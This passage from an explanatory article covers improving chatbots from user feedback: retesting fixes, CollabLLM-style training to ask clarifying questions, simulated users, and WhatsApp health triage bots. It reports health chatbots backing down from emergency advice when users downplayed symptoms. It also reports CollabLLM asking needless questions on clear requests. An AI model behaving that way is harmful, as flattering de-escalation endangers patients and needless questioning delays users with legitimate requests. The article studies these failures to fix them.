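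They then had two models revise the faulty answers, with and without the user's complaint. With the complaint, the share of problems fixed rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. An AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed. It agreed only weakly with a human reviewer on these real conversations, but agreed well on a separate set of answers with deliberately inserted errors. On that set, the share fixed rose from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen. These results show that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to, but not that the model will do better with the next user.

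### Why the retest needs new people and new tasks

Someone who has watched a chatbot overlook their diabetes will probably mention it next time, so the chatbot may seem better even if it hasn't changed. The fix can also be too narrow. If a developer instructed the model to ask about diabetes whenever someone is vomiting, it would pass the vomiting case described earlier but would be no better at finding out about the long car ride that led to a swollen calf.

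A model can also appear to improve by chance. If a model fails 30% of the time on every task, and a developer reruns only the failed tasks on the same model, it will pass about 70% of them. To rule this out, the developer can randomly assign new participants to the old and new versions and give both groups the same new tasks. Rerunning the original cases is still useful for checking that the fault is gone, and rerunning some that the old version handled well helps check that nothing else has broken.

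An AI judge may be a poor substitute for people in the retest, since a developer who relied on one could discard a fix that worked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where the revision based on the user's complaint had fixed the problem and the other revision had not. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of the real conversations, an AI judge preferred the fixed answer only 34% of the time. Some labels in the real conversations may be wrong, but even with inserted errors, the judge preferred the fixed answer only 54.6% of the time.

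### Training a model to ask

The simplest fix is to tell models to ask questions first, but doing so did not reveal the diabetes in the vomiting case. Developers can also train a model to ask, using the standard RLHF steps. Annotators would write good clarifying questions for the model to imitate, or rank possible replies, some of which ask a question.

Ranking is hard because the annotator has to judge a question before anyone has answered it. A question can seem unhelpful next to a complete answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *CollabLLM* that standard training discourages questions because it rewards each reply on its own.

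The alternative is to score a question by what happens later. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that simulates the rest of the conversation after each candidate question and scores the question by how accurate the final answer is. The developer then trains the model to prefer the questions with the best scores. In decision theory, the value of asking is:

value of a question = expected result after hearing the reply − expected result of acting now

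Suppose a user asks a model for a flight to Portland, and 60% of such users mean the city in Oregon and 40% the one in Maine. If the right city scores 1 and the wrong one 0, guessing Oregon scores 0.6 on average. Asking which city the user means raises that to 1, and the gain of 0.4 is more than the 0.1 the user loses in time and patience. If 95% of users mean Oregon, asking gains only 0.05, which is less than that loss, so the model should guess.

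Developers can also learn from how users reply to a model's answers. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants only "yes" or "no" and complains when the model answers in a sentence. The paper's method shows the model the complaint and recalculates how likely it would be to write each word of its original answer. Training then discourages the words that have become less likely, without an annotator labeling anything.

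### CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues, from Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, trained a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a reward for whole conversations:

reward = task success − length penalty + engagement score

The definition of success depends on the task. For a maths problem, it means getting the final answer right. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. An AI judge scores engagement from 0 to 1.

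The method scores a reply by continuing the conversation several times, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user, and averaging the rewards. In an invented example, a model can either write code immediately or first ask about the user's requirements. If writing code immediately leads to a correct solution in half the continuations, the average reward might be 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.6. If asking first leads to a correct solution in 90% of them and shortens the conversation, the average might be 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.3, so training makes the model more likely to ask.

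Looking ahead is essential because a question contains no solution, so it has zero task success when judged alone. The researchers found that simulating two further turns gave a good balance between results and the computation required.

In tests with simulated users, CollabLLM did 18.5% better on the tasks, on average, than the same Llama model instructed to ask questions. That gain is relative, and the absolute gains were modest. For example, accuracy on hard maths problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

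The researchers also tested CollabLLM with 201 people from MTurk. Each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement over at least eight turns with CollabLLM, the original Llama, or Llama with the instruction. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% gave their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original Llama. They also finished 10.4% faster. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 60 people, so the margin of error on the 18-point difference in ratings is also about 18 points. The difference in how many people found the assistant highly engaging (63.8% compared with 42.6%) is less likely to be due to chance.

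One participant said the assistant made them "think of things you never thought of". Another complained of having to repeat information. A strength of the study is that the people who gave these ratings had not supplied the training feedback. However, they rated their own documents, which no independent readers judged.

### Later work with better simulated users

CollabLLM's simulated user was an ordinary language model told to play a role. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether that choice matters. They trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a role-playing model, and another was a model they had further trained on the users' side of real chatbot conversations.

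Next, 283 people on Prolific did writing tasks with two assistants side by side for at least five turns. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing user.

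This makes CollabLLM's success harder to take for granted, although Suh and colleagues used a different assistant and reward, so they did not repeat its experiment. It also complicates the earlier finding that simulators trained to imitate users did badly in customer-service tests. A simulator that can't reliably follow a set task may still be useful for training, because it exposes the assistant to vague and awkward messages.

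Suh and colleagues also found an inexpensive way to spot the problem before recruiting anyone. When the role-playing model acted as the user, AI judges gave the two trained assistants almost the same score, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the more realistic user, the assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. A developer who tests an assistant only with the simulated user from its training would miss this gap.

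Simulated users can still work for a narrower task. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from long descriptions of photographs and trained a model to recover them by questioning a simulated user who knew the full description. The model was rewarded for the share of removed details it recovered, which rose from 27.7% to 78.2% in simulation. It barely improved when it couldn't ask questions, so it had learned to ask better questions and not just to guess better.

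In a preregistered study, 76 people then tried to recreate photographs by writing a description and answering questions for as long as they liked. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained model, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The final images were also slightly closer to the photographs, but the study didn't measure whether people liked them more. A role-playing user may have been good enough here because the reward came from known facts, whereas Suh and colleagues relied on AI judges' opinions. The participants were all native English speakers, and they had a fixed target to look at, unlike someone who is still deciding what they want.

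### Triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India

In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to find and fix failures in three real WhatsApp health chatbots. One coaches women in Kenya on diabetes and lifestyle, one helps teachers and parents in South Africa with children's hearing problems, and one decides who can safely join a breathing-exercise programme in India. The lead researchers work at UserTrace, the company behind the method, and others work for the organisations running the chatbots, so they all had an interest in showing that the method works.

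The team based its simulated users on real ones. Local experts who ran the chatbots read samples of past conversations to learn how people wrote and what limited their choices. The experts then reviewed the simulated conversations over several rounds until they judged them realistic enough. One simulated user is a Kenyan woman who mixes Swahili and English and can't afford the brown rice and oats the chatbot keeps recommending. Some simulated users in India know their medicines only by colour and shape.

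Over more than 5,000 turns, the most serious failure was that chatbots recognised an emergency and then reversed that assessment. A woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less. When she added that she had felt a couple of movements and that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot said this "can be normal", although she had given no medical reason for less concern. Both the general-purpose models (ChatGPT and Claude) and MedGemma, an open model adapted for medicine, made this kind of mistake. MedGemma also missed important details in Hindi and mixed Hindi–English, such as "only for a week", though it handled English well.

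The team added rules to the chatbots' instructions, which fixed only some failures. In Kenya, the software around the model was partly at fault. The system could close a conversation when the user said "thanks", even if an emergency was unresolved. When it alerted a clinician, it also sent the user back to the main menu, so one simulated user's message about voices telling her to harm her baby reached a menu instead of a person. The team blocked these endings and passed such conversations to a human operator. The team also rewrote the system's emergency criteria, which had left out pregnancy.

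| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya: emergency advice held when the user played down symptoms | 2 of 9 scenarios | All scenarios |
| Kenya: stayed within its role (ChatGPT) | 40% | 95% |
| South Africa: communicated well (MedGemma) | 26% | 95% |
| India: correct decision about joining | 86% | 92% |
| India: unsafe admissions to the programme | 4 of 18 | 0 of 14 |

These figures are encouraging but are a poor measure of how much the chatbot improved. The team added scenarios between rounds, from 15 to 55 in Kenya, so the before and after scores cover different tests. In Kenya's first three rounds, the chatbot also retained information about the previous simulated user, and once addressed a farmer as a new mother. Zero unsafe admissions out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. In one South African case, a child had signs of meningitis. The revised chatbot no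 longer agreed that the parent could wait until morning, but it still only advised going to a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

Clinicians reviewed the results, but every retest used simulated patients, so Mittal and colleagues still call for live monitoring. Real users vary more than simulated ones, their conversations are longer, and an update to the underlying model could undo a fix. Satisfaction scores are unlikely to reveal this failure because, as Cheng and colleagues found, people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

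### What the questions cost

Training a model to ask more clarifying questions can make it ask them when the user's question is already clear. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on a set of ambiguous and clear questions. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16.3% for the original Llama, but it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, compared with 90.4% for Llama.

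Whether CollabLLM improves on the original model depends on how often users' questions are ambiguous. If 10% are ambiguous, the original model makes the right choice 83% of the time and CollabLLM 70%. CollabLLM makes the right choice more often only if more than about a third are ambiguous. This calculation treats a needless question and a wrong guess as equally bad, but a needless question usually wastes a few seconds, while a wrong guess about chest pain could do far more harm.

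Asking questions saved time in two of these studies, but conversations with the Wayfinding AI averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 3.7 for ordinary Gemini. The image model asked fewer questions partly by making each one about 21 words longer, and people wrote longer replies. Someone who finds reading or typing difficult might prefer five short questions to three long ones.

Answering questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. The researchers had prepared the assistant's answers in advance and planted an error in two of every three. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that the user could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would arrive after their deadline.

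People who had answered questions felt better understood and spent less time reading the answer, 55 seconds compared with 81. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, and were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision they had been asked about. Some of this greater acceptance may be reasonable, since the answers they received fitted their preferences better and they also accepted more of the correct ones. In real use, questions should also prevent some errors, but at these acceptance rates they would have to prevent a quarter of all faulty answers to keep the number that people accept from rising.

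### Who benefits from a fix

The studies with human participants all retested the models on new people, but most of these people were much like those a developer would recruit anyway. The Wayfinding AI's participants were all in the US, and Zheng and colleagues also required English as a first language. The results therefore support the claim that training can help people who played no part in it, but they provide little evidence about people with a different language, dialect or level of expertise.

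As with safety ratings, an average can hide harm to one of these groups. If a fix raises the success rate from 70% to 80% for nine in ten users but lowers it from 60% to 50% for the rest, the overall rate still rises from 69% to 77%.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to match the user's dialect instead of always replying in Standard English. When the training examples rewarded only dialect, the model used more dialect than the user did and imposed it on people who hadn't used any. Adding examples that rewarded Standard English replies to Standard English users gave a similar improvement, with no detectable increase in dialect in replies to those users.

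In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), additional training against dialect bias had mixed results. When models compared texts directly, their bias fell for traits such as rudeness and aggression but rose for others, including intelligence and laziness, so a developer who checked only rudeness would have missed the increases.

*DialectGen* (2025) tests image models on dialect words that the models may interpret literally or fail to recognize. For example, "carnal" in "a man hiking with his carnal" means a close friend. One kind of additional training helped only slightly, and the model occasionally drew two people. The benchmark also scores the same requests in Standard American English, so developers can see whether a fix for dialect speakers makes the model worse for others.

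Expertise needs the same kind of check, since a question that helps a beginner may only delay a specialist who has already given the relevant facts. The main results of CollabLLM and its successors don't separate beginners from experts. A developer could randomly assign beginners and experts to the old and new versions, but would need enough people in each group to detect a loss as well as a gain. If 100 people in a group try each version and about 64% succeed, a change of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance.
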